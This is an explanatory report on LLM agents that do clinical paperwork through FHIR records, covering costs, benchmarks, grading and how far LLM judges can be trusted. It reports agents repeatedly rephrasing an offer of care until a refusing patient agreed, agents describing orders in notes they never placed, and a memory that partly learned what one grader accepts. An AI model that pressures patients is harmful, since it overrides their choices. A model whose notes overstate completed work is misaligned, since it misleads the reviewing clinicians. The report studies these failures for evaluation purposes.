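# Automating clinical workflows with LLM agents: task completion, tool use and overhead

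## What is a clinical workflow agent?

A clinical workflow agent is a program that uses a large language model to do office work in a patient's medical record over several steps. A doctor might ask it to follow up a laboratory result, prepare a referral or fill in an insurer's form. As in any agent, the model runs in a loop. It chooses an action, such as looking something up in the record, and uses what it gets back to choose the next action until it stops. The program leaves a draft order, a note or a completed form for someone to check. A basic chatbot may run on the same model, but it only returns text and waits for the next message.

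Clinical workflow agents target paperwork because clinicians spend so much time on it. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) analysed usage data from the record systems of five American academic medical centres, covering 8,581 clinicians. Those without an AI scribe, which is software that drafts a visit note from the recorded conversation, averaged about seven hours in the record system for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. They spent about 2.6 hours on documentation, and did about 3.5 hours of their record work outside scheduled hours. Access to a scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation, a small fraction of the seven hours. In emergency departments, *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* (July 2026), based on 20 observed shifts, found that computer work took up more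 than a third of the shift, or about half an hour per scheduled hour when after-shift work is included. Software could not save all of this time, since reading a chart is part of deciding what to do for the patient.

### Models, tokens and records

Developers train a large language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes its answers by predicting one token at a time. Developers also count and price model use in tokens. *Pricing*, Anthropic's price list for its Claude models, equates one token with roughly three quarters of an English word. Input tokens (what the model reads) and output tokens (what it writes) have separate prices. The context window is the most text a model can take into account at one time, which is a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, for Anthropic's recent models.

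Clinics and hospitals keep patients' data, orders and notes in an electronic health record (EHR). An order is an instruction to do something, such as fill a prescription, run a test or make a referral. A note is a clinician's written account of a visit or a decision. Patients' charts are long. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on the records of 100 Stanford patients, and five years of selected data came to 785,207 entries, or nearly 8,000 per patient. At 100 tokens per entry, the average chart would fill more than 75% of a one-million-token context window, so it is more practical for an agent to search the chart than to read all of it.

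Outside software usually reaches a chart through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the common standard for reading and writing health records. FHIR divides a chart into "resources", such as an Observation for a laboratory result or a blood pressure, a Condition for a diagnosis, and a MedicationRequest for a prescription. Under the rules of HL7, the standards body behind FHIR, software uses the standard web commands GET to read and search resources, POST to create them, and PUT to update them. The National Library of Medicine's *Health Data Standards and Terminologies* gives the example of a patient who opens an app to see her medications. The app sends her record system a GET request with her patient number.

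### Four designs

The simplest way to use a language model with a patient's chart is to call it once. For example, software puts a cholesterol result and a medication list into a prompt, and the model returns a draft message to the patient. An automatic search may gather the text beforehand, but the model does not choose what to gather.

A fixed pipeline runs several LLM calls in an order set by a programmer. One call might extract the cholesterol value from a scanned letter, ordinary code might compare it with a threshold, and a second call might draft the advice. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024), a guide for developers, recommends such pipelines for well-defined tasks because they are predictable and consistent. They do less well with patients whose situations the programmer did not foresee.

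A single agent has no set path. The model receives the request and a list of tools, and at each turn it may issue a tool call, a structured request to outside software, for example to search for laboratory results or create an order. The harness, the software that runs the loop, sends the call to the outside software and returns the result to the model. Anthropic's guide recommends agents for open-ended problems in which nobody can predict the number of steps.

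Several agents can also share a task under an orchestrator, a controller that hands out parts of the work and collects the results. One agent might review the patient's medications while another fills in the insurer's form. The orchestrator is often a language model itself, which reads the request and decides how to split it up. Whether a design has one agent or several, the whole system around the models, including tools, prompts, memory, checks and hand-offs, is called an agentic pipeline.

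Anthropic advises using the simplest design that works, because agents cost more, run more slowly and can compound their own errors. In *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology*, Ngo, Tian and colleagues (2026) reach the same view about hospital work and add that some tasks need no model at all. Ordinary rules can send every third biopsy to the next free pathologist. A language model helps with input that rules handle poorly, such as a message that Dr. Lee is leaving at two o'clock. Ngo and colleagues expect most real systems to combine the two. In one of their sketches, a model recognises a new diagnosis of colorectal cancer in a draft report. The system then follows a fixed table of permitted steps to look for an earlier cancer, check whether the report already includes the required stain, and order the stain if it does not.

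Early research has focused more on elaborate systems that give advice than on agents that place orders. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviewed 49 studies published between October 2023 and June 2025 and found a full multi-agent design in about 82 percent of them. About 59 percent had nothing for treatment planning or prescribing, and about 92 percent had no way to start work in response to an event in the record, such as the arrival of a result.

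### One cholesterol result, step by step

Suppose a primary-care doctor types, "Mr. Hale's cholesterol is back. Please follow it up. He's 58 and doesn't smoke." The patient and the numbers are invented, but the agent works like the one Jiang and colleagues built. Their prompt gives the model its instructions, the request and a description of nine FHIR functions. In each round, the model must respond with a GET request, a POST request or a "finish" command. The harness returns the raw result of each search to the model. The invented clinic adds two tools, a risk calculator and a function that files notes.

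| Round | What the model sends | What comes back | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search laboratory results: patient number, cholesterol panel, past year | Total cholesterol 240, HDL 44, LDL 162 mg/dL, four days old | Reads |
| 2 | Search medications: patient number, current prescriptions | Loratadine 10 mg daily; no statin | Reads |
| 3 | Search vital signs: patient number, latest blood pressure | 138/84 mmHg | Reads |
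| 4 | Search diagnoses: patient number | Hay fever, arthritis of the knee; no diabetes | Reads |
| 5 | Calculate risk: age, sex, smoking, diabetes, cholesterol, blood pressure | 11 percent risk of heart attack or stroke within ten years | None; the calculator sits outside the record |
| 6 | Create medication order: atorvastatin 20 mg daily, status "draft" | Confirmation and an order number | Writes |
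| 7 | Create note: result, risk, proposed treatment | Confirmation and a note number | Writes |
| 8 | Finish: draft order and note are ready for review | Nothing; the loop ends | None |

In FHIR form, the first call is a single line containing the word GET, the resource name Observation, the patient's number and a code for the test. The order in round 6 is longer, with POST followed by structured data that includes the drug, dose, patient and date.

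Nobody wrote this sequence in advance. If the search in round 2 had found an existing statin prescription, adding a second would have been a mistake, and a sensible next step would have been to check whether Mr. Hale was taking the first. A fixed pipeline needs a branch for that case and for every other case the programmer can foresee. An agent instead chooses its next step based on what the search returned, and it can choose wrongly.

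The two writing calls deserve more caution than the searches. A bad search wastes a turn or misleads the steps after it, while a bad order or note stays in the chart, where the next clinician may rely on it. FHIR offers some protection because orders carry a status, and HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* includes "draft" as a possible status for orders such as tests and referrals. In the invented clinic, a draft prescription has no effect until the doctor approves it, a step called sign-off. Ngo and colleagues describe further limits that a hospital can build into the tools: confining a tool to one patient, making it read-only, logging each call, or holding any change to the record until a person approves it. They prefer such limits to instructions in the prompt. Conventional software enforces a permission every time, whereas a language model may fail to follow an instruction.

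The model's only information about the record is what the harness returns. Jiang and colleagues used this in their test. Their harness checked that the data in the POST requests were in readable form and reported success without carrying out the requests, so they didn't have to restore the test record after each task. For the same reason, the closing message in round 8 doesn't prove that the task is complete, which depends on what the chart now contains.

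An agent also needs a way to stop when it does not finish by itself. Jiang and colleagues cap each task at eight rounds, exactly the number Mr. Hale's case takes, and count any longer run as a failure. Other systems hand the task back to a person when information is missing or contradictory. Anthropic's agent software ends each run with a record of the tokens used, the cost, and whether the agent finished or hit a limit.

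### Why input grows faster than the number of steps

A language model keeps no memory between calls. To choose its action in round 6, the model in Mr. Hale's case needs the request, the tool descriptions, and all five earlier calls with their results. The harness therefore usually resends everything at every turn. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide to the interface that software uses to access Claude, describes this as normal. Anthropic is also testing "message threads", in which its servers keep the conversation and the harness sends only what is new, though the model still has to process the whole history.

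If a run starts with *s* tokens and each turn adds *a*, the total input over *n* turns is *ns* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2. The second term grows with the square of the number of turns. The table below assumes *s* = 2,000, *a* = 1,000 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's October 2026 price of $2 per million input tokens.

| | 10 turns | 30 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Input on the last turn | 11,000 tokens | 31,000 tokens |
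| Input over the whole run | 65,000 tokens | 495,000 tokens |
| Price of the input | $0.13 | $0.99 |
| Price of the input with caching | $0.04 | $0.17 |

Three times as many turns use 7.6 times as many input tokens. Output tokens add to the bill at five times the input price, but the model generates each one only once. Larger search results also increase the input. A search that returns a year of raw laboratory data can add far more than 1,000 tokens, and the harness resends them on every later turn.

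Caching makes this repetition cheaper. The developer stores the part of the prompt that its servers have already processed and charges less to reuse it. On most of its models, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and a tenth of the normal price each time a later call reuses it. Newer models have steeper discounts, down to a fortieth of the normal price on Claude Fable 5.1. In the example, caching removes about 70 percent of the input cost of the short run and 83 percent of the long one. The long run then costs 4.4 times as much as the short one, so the cost still grows faster than the number of turns, but much less steeply than without caching.

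This scheme does not always suit clinical work. If the agent has to wait more than five minutes for approval because the doctor is with a patient, the stored history expires and the user is charged for processing all of it again on the next call. Anthropic also offers one-hour storage, but storing the text costs twice the normal input price. Ngo and colleagues warn that models may not reliably use instructions or evidence deep in a long history, even if all of it fits in the context window.

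### Three ways into the record

Mr. Hale's agent used FHIR, the tidiest route, in which each call has a defined form and returns labelled data. However, Ngo and colleagues note that health systems have implemented FHIR unevenly, and that local work queues, rules and task lists may not be visible through it. What outside software may change also depends on the vendor. Epic, whose EHR all five centres in the scribe study used, has a catalogue called *By Interface Type* that lists reading, searching, creating and updating separately for each kind of resource. For the resource that describes body structures, software can only read and search records of teeth, but it can also create and update records of radiotherapy volumes.

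Other tool interfaces can reach what FHIR leaves out, such as a hospital's scheduling system or its library of treatment policies. Each of these once needed a custom connection to each model. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, is meant to standardise how models discover and call tools. It complements FHIR, because a model can call a tool through the protocol and the tool can then fetch data from the chart through FHIR. Epic's developer documentation now includes a page on the protocol next to the FHIR material. Epic also already sells built-in language-model functions such as note summaries and prior-authorization responses.

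The last route is for the agent to operate a program through its screen. The harness sends the model a screenshot, the model returns a mouse movement, a click or some typing, and the harness sends a new screenshot. In principle, an agent can use any program this way that a clerk can, including an insurer's website with no API. However, this route takes more tokens and turns. According to Anthropic's price list, the definitions of its mouse-and-keyboard tools alone add about 4,500 input tokens to a request, more than twice the starting prompt in the example above, and each screenshot adds further input tokens. Opening a chart, finding the laboratory tab and scrolling to a result may take several turns, compared with one through FHIR.

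Screen access also makes it harder to tell reading from writing. With FHIR, a harness can distinguish a search from a new order by the first word of the request. A click has no such label and may open a result or sign a prescription, depending on where it lands. A hospital that wants a read-only agent that uses the screen therefore has to give it a user account that cannot sign anything.

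## How is it decided that a clinical task is complete?

An agent's closing message is weak evidence that it finished the job, so researchers usually rely on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with rules for scoring. The three most relevant here are from 2026. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks adapted from real cases in which primary-care doctors asked specialists for advice. *HEALTHADMINBENCH* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) contains 135 tasks about prior authorization, denied claims and orders for medical equipment, which agents carry out through on-screen interfaces. *χ-Bench*, or CHI-Bench (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), contains 75 tasks set in simulated hospital and insurer software.

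The scoring rules cover four conditions. The work must include every required element, such as the dose in a prescription or the reason for a referral. The agent must have carried out every required action, not just described it. It must not have added anything unsafe. Chen and colleagues, for instance, fail an agent that changes the record of a patient who is not part of the task. Finally, the agent must have stopped if the task should not go ahead.

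An agent can complete a task correctly by stopping. In one of Bedi and colleagues' tasks, a patient needs a feeding pump, and her insurer requires a face-to-face evaluation from the past six months, but the one in her chart is older. To complete the task, the agent must leave the order on the worklist and explain the hold in a note. It fails if it sends the fax to the supplier. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a set of 750 chart audits, also scores whether agents defer cases that they cannot resolve reliably.

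### A discharge note that reads well

Suppose a hospital doctor asks an agent to prepare the discharge of Mrs. Ortega, a fictional 74-year-old treated for heart failure. The agent files this summary: "Mrs. Ortega improved on intravenous diuretics and lost four kilograms. She goes home on furosemide and spironolactone. She will have her potassium and kidney function tested in one week and see a cardiologist within two weeks." The hospital's checklist for her discharge has six items.

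| Required item | In the note | In the chart after the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| Account of the stay | Yes | Note filed |
| Furosemide prescription | Yes | Draft order |
| Spironolactone prescription | Yes | Draft order |
| Cardiology referral | Yes | Draft referral |
| Potassium and kidney test in one week | Yes | No order |
| Ibuprofen stopped | No | Still an active prescription |

The note describes her stay accurately, and a busy reader might approve it even though nobody has ordered the blood test and her chart still lists the ibuprofen she takes for her knee. Spironolactone can raise potassium to a dangerous level, ibuprofen adds to that risk, and the blood test would let her doctors detect the rise. The correct action also depends on what is in the chart. If her potassium that morning had been 5.8 mmol/L, well above normal, the agent should have held back the spironolactone and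 asked the doctor.

Both gaps are common in real output. Liu and colleagues compared the failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, two models from the first half of 2026, and found that the main failure to act was naming the right action in the note without creating the order. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI scribes in which omissions made up between 54 and 86 percent of all errors.

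### Intentions and end states

A grader that reads only Mrs. Ortega's note would credit the agent with the blood test even if the agent never ordered it. Grading the tool calls is stricter. The grader in Jiang and colleagues' MedAgentBench does this by comparing the content of each write request with rules for the correct order. This tests whether an agent knows what to order and how to express it in FHIR, but it cannot detect an order that a real record system would have rejected.

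An end-state check examines the record after the agent has stopped. The clinical benchmarks took the idea from customer service. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) had agents serve simulated shop and airline customers, then compared the final database with the one the correct changes would have produced. Liu and colleagues give each task its own FHIR server, which saves the agent's orders, and query it afterwards. They count only entries dated after the task began, so that an old prescription is not counted as a new one. In Mrs. Ortega's case, the query would find no test order, whatever the note contains.

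These two checks catch different mistakes. Yao and colleagues require the whole database to match, so any extra change fails the task. They can do this because they wrote each task to allow only one outcome. Clinical tasks rarely have only one acceptable outcome, and Liu and colleagues search for an order with the expected drug and a dose within an acceptable range. This search succeeds even if there is also a second, harmful order, unless someone has written a check for that order.

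End-state checks also can't show whether the agent looked up the information it needed, because a search leaves the chart unchanged. An agent that orders potassium without checking the patient's potassium level leaves the same order as one that checked. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, deleted the required laboratory search from 38 correct MedAgentBench runs, and the benchmark's grader still passed all 38. In nine of 587 unaltered runs that the grader passed, the agent rightly placed no order but had never retrieved the result that would justify the decision. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by grading the log of events along with the final record.

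### Partial credit or all-or-nothing

Most benchmarks divide a task into subtasks or checkpoints and grade each one. If an agent passes four of the six checks for a patient's discharge, it scores 67 percent with partial credit and zero under an all-or-nothing rule.

Partial credit rewards progress and shows developers where their agents fail, but it lets easy items make up for dangerous omissions. In the example, the four finished items count twice as much as the two that protect Mrs. Ortega from high potassium. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a study by Ismail and colleagues in which models covered low-stakes administrative items well but often left out urgent steps, such as sending a patient to emergency care. The paper recommends capping the whole score when a safety-critical step is omitted.

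All three benchmarks use all-or-nothing scoring as their main measure. It suits work such as prior authorization, where one missing document can cause a request to fail. But it doesn't show how close an agent came to completing the task, and an agent that leaves one line out of a note gets the same zero as one that prescribes for the wrong patient. Scores also depend on how many checks the designers set for each task, since each extra check is another chance to fail. HealthAdminBench has about 13 checks per task and PhysicianBench about 7, so a lower score on HealthAdminBench does not by itself mean a weaker agent.

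### One attempt or three

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that an agent completes in full in a single attempt, usually averaged over several runs. Pass@3 is the share it completes in at least one of three attempts, and pass^3 is the share it completes in all three. The table shows ten invented discharge tasks.

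| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 3 |
| 2 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 3 |
| 3 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 3 |
| 4 | Pass | Pass | Fail | 2 |
| 5 | Pass | Fail | Pass | 2 |
| 6 | Fail | Pass | Pass | 2 |
| 7 | Pass | Fail | Fail | 1 |
| 8 | Fail | Fail | Pass | 1 |
| 9 | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0 |
| 10 | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0 |

The agent passed 17 of 30 attempts, so pass@1 is 57 percent. It passed eight of the ten tasks at least once, so pass@3 is 80 percent. It passed three tasks every time, so pass^3 is 30 percent.

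Yao and colleagues, who introduced the pass^k measure, give formulas for any number of attempts. If an agent passes a task *c* times in *n* attempts, the task contributes 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*) to pass@*k* and C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*) to pass^*k*, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With three attempts and *k* = 3, each task contributes either one or zero, so both measures can be calculated by counting the tasks passed at least once and the tasks passed all three times.

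Published figures do not always follow this rule. Liu and colleagues report a pass@3 of 57.4 percent for GPT-5.5, but counting the tasks passed out of 100 must give a whole number. Their figure fits a different formula, 1 − (1 − *c*/3)³, where *c* is the number of successful attempts out of three. This formula gives a task passed once in three attempts 0.70 of a point instead of a full one. A plain count would give 62 percent. Their pass^3 figures are whole numbers and match a plain count.

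The most useful measure depends on how the attempts are used. Pass@3 suits programming, where automatic tests can pick the working version out of three. A clinician normally gets one draft, and would have to check all three against the chart to choose the best. Pass@1 gives the chance that the one draft is complete, and pass^3 shows whether the agent can be relied on to do the same task again. In the table, the agent passed six tasks on its first attempt but only three of those on both later attempts, so a doctor who trusted the agent after one success would have misjudged it on the other three.

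Pass^3 also distinguishes between agents with the same pass@1 score. An agent that always passed the same tasks would score about 57 percent on both measures, while one with a 57 percent chance on every task would score about 18 percent on pass^3. Three attempts are still a modest test, since an agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time will pass all three about half the time. Yao and colleagues tested up to eight attempts, and on their 2024 retail tasks GPT-4o's score fell from about 61 percent for one attempt to about 25 percent for passing all eight.

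### Code, text extraction and LLM judges

Liu and colleagues use three kinds of grader. One is a program, which is enough when the answer is in a structured field. For example, a short program could check for Mrs. Ortega's new spironolactone order. A program gives the same result every time, but it covers only what the programmer thought to check. Ghafouri's rule-based checker caught every skipped laboratory search but missed all 60 runs with a valid code for the wrong test, drug or referral.

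Some values have one correct answer but appear in free text. To grade a stroke-risk score, Liu and colleagues calculate the correct value from the chart, use a language model to find the value in the agent's note, and compare the two with code.

Some evaluations use an LLM judge, a language model that grades free text against written criteria, for questions such as whether a note gives a sound reason for a treatment. In HealthAdminBench, code grades 1,177 subtasks and GPT-5.4 judges the other 521. Chen and colleagues require a run to pass the coded checks and also win a majority of three votes by Claude Opus 4.7. LLM judges are attractive because they are faster than experts. *Artificial Authority* (2026) cites a study of patient-record summaries in which a judge took 22 seconds per summary and physicians took about ten minutes.

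### How far to trust a judge

Bedi and colleagues checked their judge on 60 subtasks from runs by Claude Opus 4.6, 30 that the judge had passed and 30 that it had failed. Two people reviewed each subtask without seeing the judge's verdict. The judge agreed with 112 of the 120 reviews, or 93.3 percent. The reviewers agreed with each other at the same rate, on 56 of the 60 subtasks.

That is a good result, but it covers only one model's writing. All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies the remaining disagreement. HealthAdminBench has nearly four judged subtasks per task. If people disputed 6.7 percent of verdicts, and the disputes were spread randomly across subtasks, about 23 percent of tasks would contain at least one disputed verdict. Only some of these disputes would change a task's result, because many tasks fail on other checks anyway.

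The human check in χ-Bench is smaller. One health worker, who had no part in building the benchmark, graded nine runs and agreed with the judge on 66 of 69 criteria, or 96 percent. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.706. Kappa is lower than the raw agreement because two graders who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance, in this case about 85 percent of the time.

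Changing the judge made a larger difference. When Chen and colleagues had GLM-5.2 regrade three configurations, the best one (Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness) fell from 28.0 to 21.8 percent. GPT-5.5 stayed at 20.9 percent, so the gap between them shrank from seven points to one. It is unclear whether the original judge, a Claude model, favoured the Claude agent. GLM-5.2 also lowered the score of its own predecessor, GLM-5.1, from 18.7 to 16.4 percent, and Ghafouri found no sign that judges favour their own model family after accounting for the type of error. Either way, a gap of a few points between two agents on this benchmark may come from the judge.

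LLM judges do much worse when they see only the agent's final answer. Ghafouri made 416 faulty runs by inserting a single error into correct ones, then had six open-weight models judge both versions. Given only the final answer, the judges flagged more than half of the correct runs and could not tell them from the faulty ones. When they also saw the tool calls and the record's responses, they separated the two far better and flagged only 7 percent of correct runs. Even with the full run, including the agent's reasoning, they caught only 80 percent of the runs in which the agent had not completed a required action, while code caught all of them. They caught 49 percent of runs with misreported clinical values, and some judges identified the contradiction but still passed the run.

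Omissions are especially hard to catch. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes that differ by one error. Their judges ranked the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 percent of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50 to 63 percent of pairs with an omission, where guessing would score 50 percent. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) found that judges could not reliably separate complete from incomplete chatbot answers. Fox and colleagues suggest that a judge asked whether anything is missing has no text to examine. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, though the better of two such methods caught only 37 percent of flawed notes.

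This is a reason to prefer benchmarks in which experts have already listed the required elements. A judge with "stop ibuprofen" on its list can look for that instruction in Mrs. Ortega's note. Narrow questions also help. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge and physicians sorted answers to surgical patients' questions using the same four categories, and they agreed 93.1 percent of the time. But success on one criterion may not carry over to another, and *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each.

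### What a pass rate leaves out

Pass rates count all failures equally, regardless of how much harm they could cause. Ghafouri rated the potential harm of each inserted error on a four-level scale, with a tenfold overdose rated worse than a tenfold underdose, but no clinician reviewed the ratings. Agents can also cause harm by pushing to complete a task. Chen and colleagues saw agents keep rephrasing an offer of care until a patient who had refused said yes, and concluded that completion alone is not an adequate measure of safety.

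Time hardly affects the score. Chen and colleagues stop a run after 30 minutes, but a pass after two minutes counts the same as one after 29. The score does not account for the clinician's corrections at all. Mrs. Ortega's discharge counts as a failure, though a doctor who noticed the two gaps could probably fix them in a minute or two. Noticing them could take much longer, because nothing in the note suggests a problem.

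A pass rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do on the same tasks. Chen and colleagues had one health worker attempt 15 of their 75 tasks. The worker completed 13, or 87 percent, far above the best agent's 28 percent, but this result comes from one person on a fifth of the benchmark. Clinicians may do less well against stricter checklists. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the visits and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

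## How much of a physician's ordering and documentation work do agents complete?

Agents complete most short ordering tasks when the instruction states the rule to apply, and the best score on the main benchmark for these tasks is 98 percent. They complete fewer than half of the longer tasks in which they must work out what a patient needs, place the orders and write the note. The best score on the main benchmark for the longer tasks is 46 percent, recorded in May 2026, before the release of today's strongest models.

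### Short orders with the rule spelled out

MedAgentBench, which Jiang and colleagues released in January 2025, has 300 tasks of ten types in a simulated medical record. Most need a single step, such as finding one laboratory value or placing one order. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67 percent of the tasks. It completed 85.33 percent of the half that only require reading the record and 54.00 percent of the half that require changing it. Most of the other models also scored higher on the reading tasks, and Jiang and colleagues suggested starting with uses that only retrieve information.

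Part of the difficulty was that the agent had to compose each web request itself, and a badly formed request could spoil a correct clinical decision. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the agent around GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and gave it a separate tool for each kind of FHIR request, so that it only had to fill in fields. They also added a calculator, a "finish" tool that puts the answer in the expected format, and a new prompt with instructions to restate the task and write a plan before acting. This agent completed 91.0 percent of the original tasks, up from 69.67 percent. Because the model changed as well as the tools, the gain does not measure the effect of the tools alone.

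The score then rose to 98.0 percent with the addition of a memory. After a failed task, a model wrote a short correction based on the instruction, the wrong answer and the grader's output, and the harness included that correction in the prompt for later tasks. In one task type, the agent must report a patient's last HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, and order a new test if the result is more than a year old. The instruction does not cover patients who have never had the test. Without the memory, the agent ordered the test for these patients only some of the time. The grader accepted only an order, and the memory added that rule to the prompt.

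A new employee learns a clinic's habits similarly, but some of the agent's improvement is learning what one grader accepts. In a real clinic, someone would have to correct the agent and check that it learned the right lesson.

The team wrote 300 more tasks to test whether the new design worked on unfamiliar ones. OpenAI's o3 model proposed them, a physician chose the ten most relevant types, and a co-author who had not seen them ran the agent without changing it. The agent completed 266, or 88.67 percent. These tasks involve more decisions than the originals, but their instructions still spell out much of the reasoning. One task's instructions include a full thyroid protocol, with the hormone level at which to treat, the starting dose and the date of the repeat test. In the team's cost analysis, tasks averaged only two or three tool calls.

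The failures often involved how a record system works. When asked to discontinue the older of two duplicate heparin orders, the agent did not submit the same medication with the status "cancelled", as the system required. When asked to stop drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, it cancelled one ondansetron order but missed another that named the drug only in free text.

By mid-2026, the original benchmark could barely distinguish strong models. In *Cura 1T* (July 2026), a model trained for healthcare scored 94.0 percent, and the best general model in the comparison scored 93.7 percent. A version trained only for this benchmark reached 97.3 percent. Before that training, the model often chose the right action but sent an order that the FHIR server rejected because a required field was missing or a code was wrong.

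The scores above 90 percent are for requests that few doctors would write. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues note that the instructions in both sets of tasks are often overly explicit, whereas clinicians give terse requests and expect the reader to fill in the rest.

### A hundred specialist consultations

PhysicianBench, from May 2026, leaves much more to the agent. Liu and colleagues built its 100 tasks, which span 21 specialties, from 185 written consultations between primary-care doctors and specialists at Stanford. To protect patients' privacy, they changed dates, demographic details and laboratory values and rewrote the notes. Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks, usually in at least two rounds.

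Each instruction gives the agent a role, a date, a patient and a list of things to deliver. The agent must find the relevant facts and decide on the drugs, doses and tests. It has nine search tools, four tools that create prescriptions, test or referral orders, appointments and messages, and one that saves documents. A task takes 27 tool calls on average, roughly ten times as many as in the MedAgentBench v2 cost analysis. The 100 tasks have 670 checkpoints, and the agent gets credit for a task only if it passes every checkpoint in it.

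Liu and colleagues ran 12 models three times each, with a limit of 100 turns per task.

| Model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass^3 (%) | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3 | 28.0 | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7 | 18.0 | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3 | 18.0 | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7 | 13.0 | 39.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0 | 9.0 | 22.3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | 18.7 | 6.0 | 35.3 |
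| Kimi-K2.6 (open) | 17.0 | 5.0 | 42.4 |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 16.7 | 6.0 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 13.7 | 2.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.7 | 1.0 | 29.7 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 30.4 |
| Grok-4.20 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

GPT-5.5 completed nearly half of the tasks in a single attempt, but only 28 percent in all three attempts. It led Claude Opus 4.6 by 14.6 points, a gap large enough to take seriously. The next three models are within four points of each other, and a different set of 100 tasks could easily change their order.

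All 12 models ran in the same simple harness of about 300 lines of code, which makes the comparison fairer but means the scores are not the highest each model could achieve. Liu and colleagues deliberately kept their prompt minimal, and scores on MedAgentBench rose a great deal with better tools and prompts. Nobody knows how much a better harness would raise scores on PhysicianBench.

The scores are also several months old. The five leading models came out between February and April 2026, and on 20 June the project's leaderboard still listed only the original 12.

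### One case from request to grade

Liu and colleagues publish one run in detail. Claude Opus 4.6 acts as an endocrinologist treating a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, which means her body makes too little cortisol. She takes 15 mg of hydrocortisone a day to replace it. In a patient portal message, she reports tiredness, little appetite, unstable blood pressure and a fast heartbeat. The agent must find the cause of her condition, judge whether her dose is adequate, propose changes, refer her for the blood pressure problem and save a management plan.

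Treatment depends on the cause. In primary adrenal insufficiency, the adrenal glands themselves fail, and patients often also need fludrocortisone to replace aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt and fluid. In secondary insufficiency, the pituitary stimulates the glands too little, but they still make aldosterone, so fludrocortisone is unnecessary and can cause high blood pressure, low potassium and fluid overload.

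The agent first searched for her diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results and vital signs. Her diagnosis list contained only "adrenal insufficiency, unspecified", and searches for several more specific codes found nothing. The agent then searched the clinical notes and found the answer in a record of a telephone call. She had secondary adrenal insufficiency, diagnosed in 2019, which her doctors attributed to long-term steroid eye drops and opioids.

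The agent called this note very informative and kept searching. It then wrote a plan of more than 14,000 characters, in which it diagnosed primary insufficiency, mainly because her level of renin, a hormone that helps control blood pressure, was high. It recommended fludrocortisone and mentioned a cardiology referral if her blood pressure stayed poorly controlled after four to six weeks, but it never created the referral.

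| Checkpoint | Grader | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve history, doses, results and trends | Code and language model | Found the records but did not report the diagnosis in them | Fail |
| Assess the dose and identify the type of insufficiency | LLM judge | Chose the wrong type | Fail |
| Propose a new hydrocortisone dose | LLM judge | Raised it from 15 to 20 mg a day | Pass |
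| Order a cardiology referral | Code | Mentioned one in the plan only | Fail |
| Give a contingency plan | LLM judge | Covered sick days and persistent blood pressure problems | Pass |
| Write a complete and safe plan | LLM judge | Repeated the wrong diagnosis and recommended fludrocortisone | Fail |

The project page lists two passes out of six. Liu and colleagues describe the failures, which leaves the new dose and the contingency plan as the passes. Partial credit would give the agent 33 percent, which is generous for a plan that adds a drug the patient should not take.

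More searching probably would not have prevented the error. The agent made 44 tool calls, well above Opus 4.6's average of 25, and had read the correct diagnosis before it wrote the wrong one. A doctor who knew the patient would probably spot the mistake at once, but a covering colleague would see a detailed argument with real laboratory values and might not look for the telephone note.

### Why tasks failed

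In the adrenal case, unlike most others, agents rarely reached an outright wrong conclusion. Liu and colleagues found that, on average across all 12 models, 50.4 percent of failed checkpoints tested clinical reasoning, 18.8 percent order creation, 18.4 percent documentation and 12.4 percent data retrieval.

The conclusion that clinical reasoning is the main bottleneck is based on shares of failures, not failure rates. If half of all checkpoints test reasoning, about half of the failures will be reasoning failures even when agents fail every type of checkpoint at the same rate. In the adrenal task, three of the six checkpoints test reasoning, and the other three test retrieval, orders and notes, one each. If the whole benchmark has a similar mix, agents fail at roughly the same rate on reasoning, orders and notes, and somewhat less often on retrieval.

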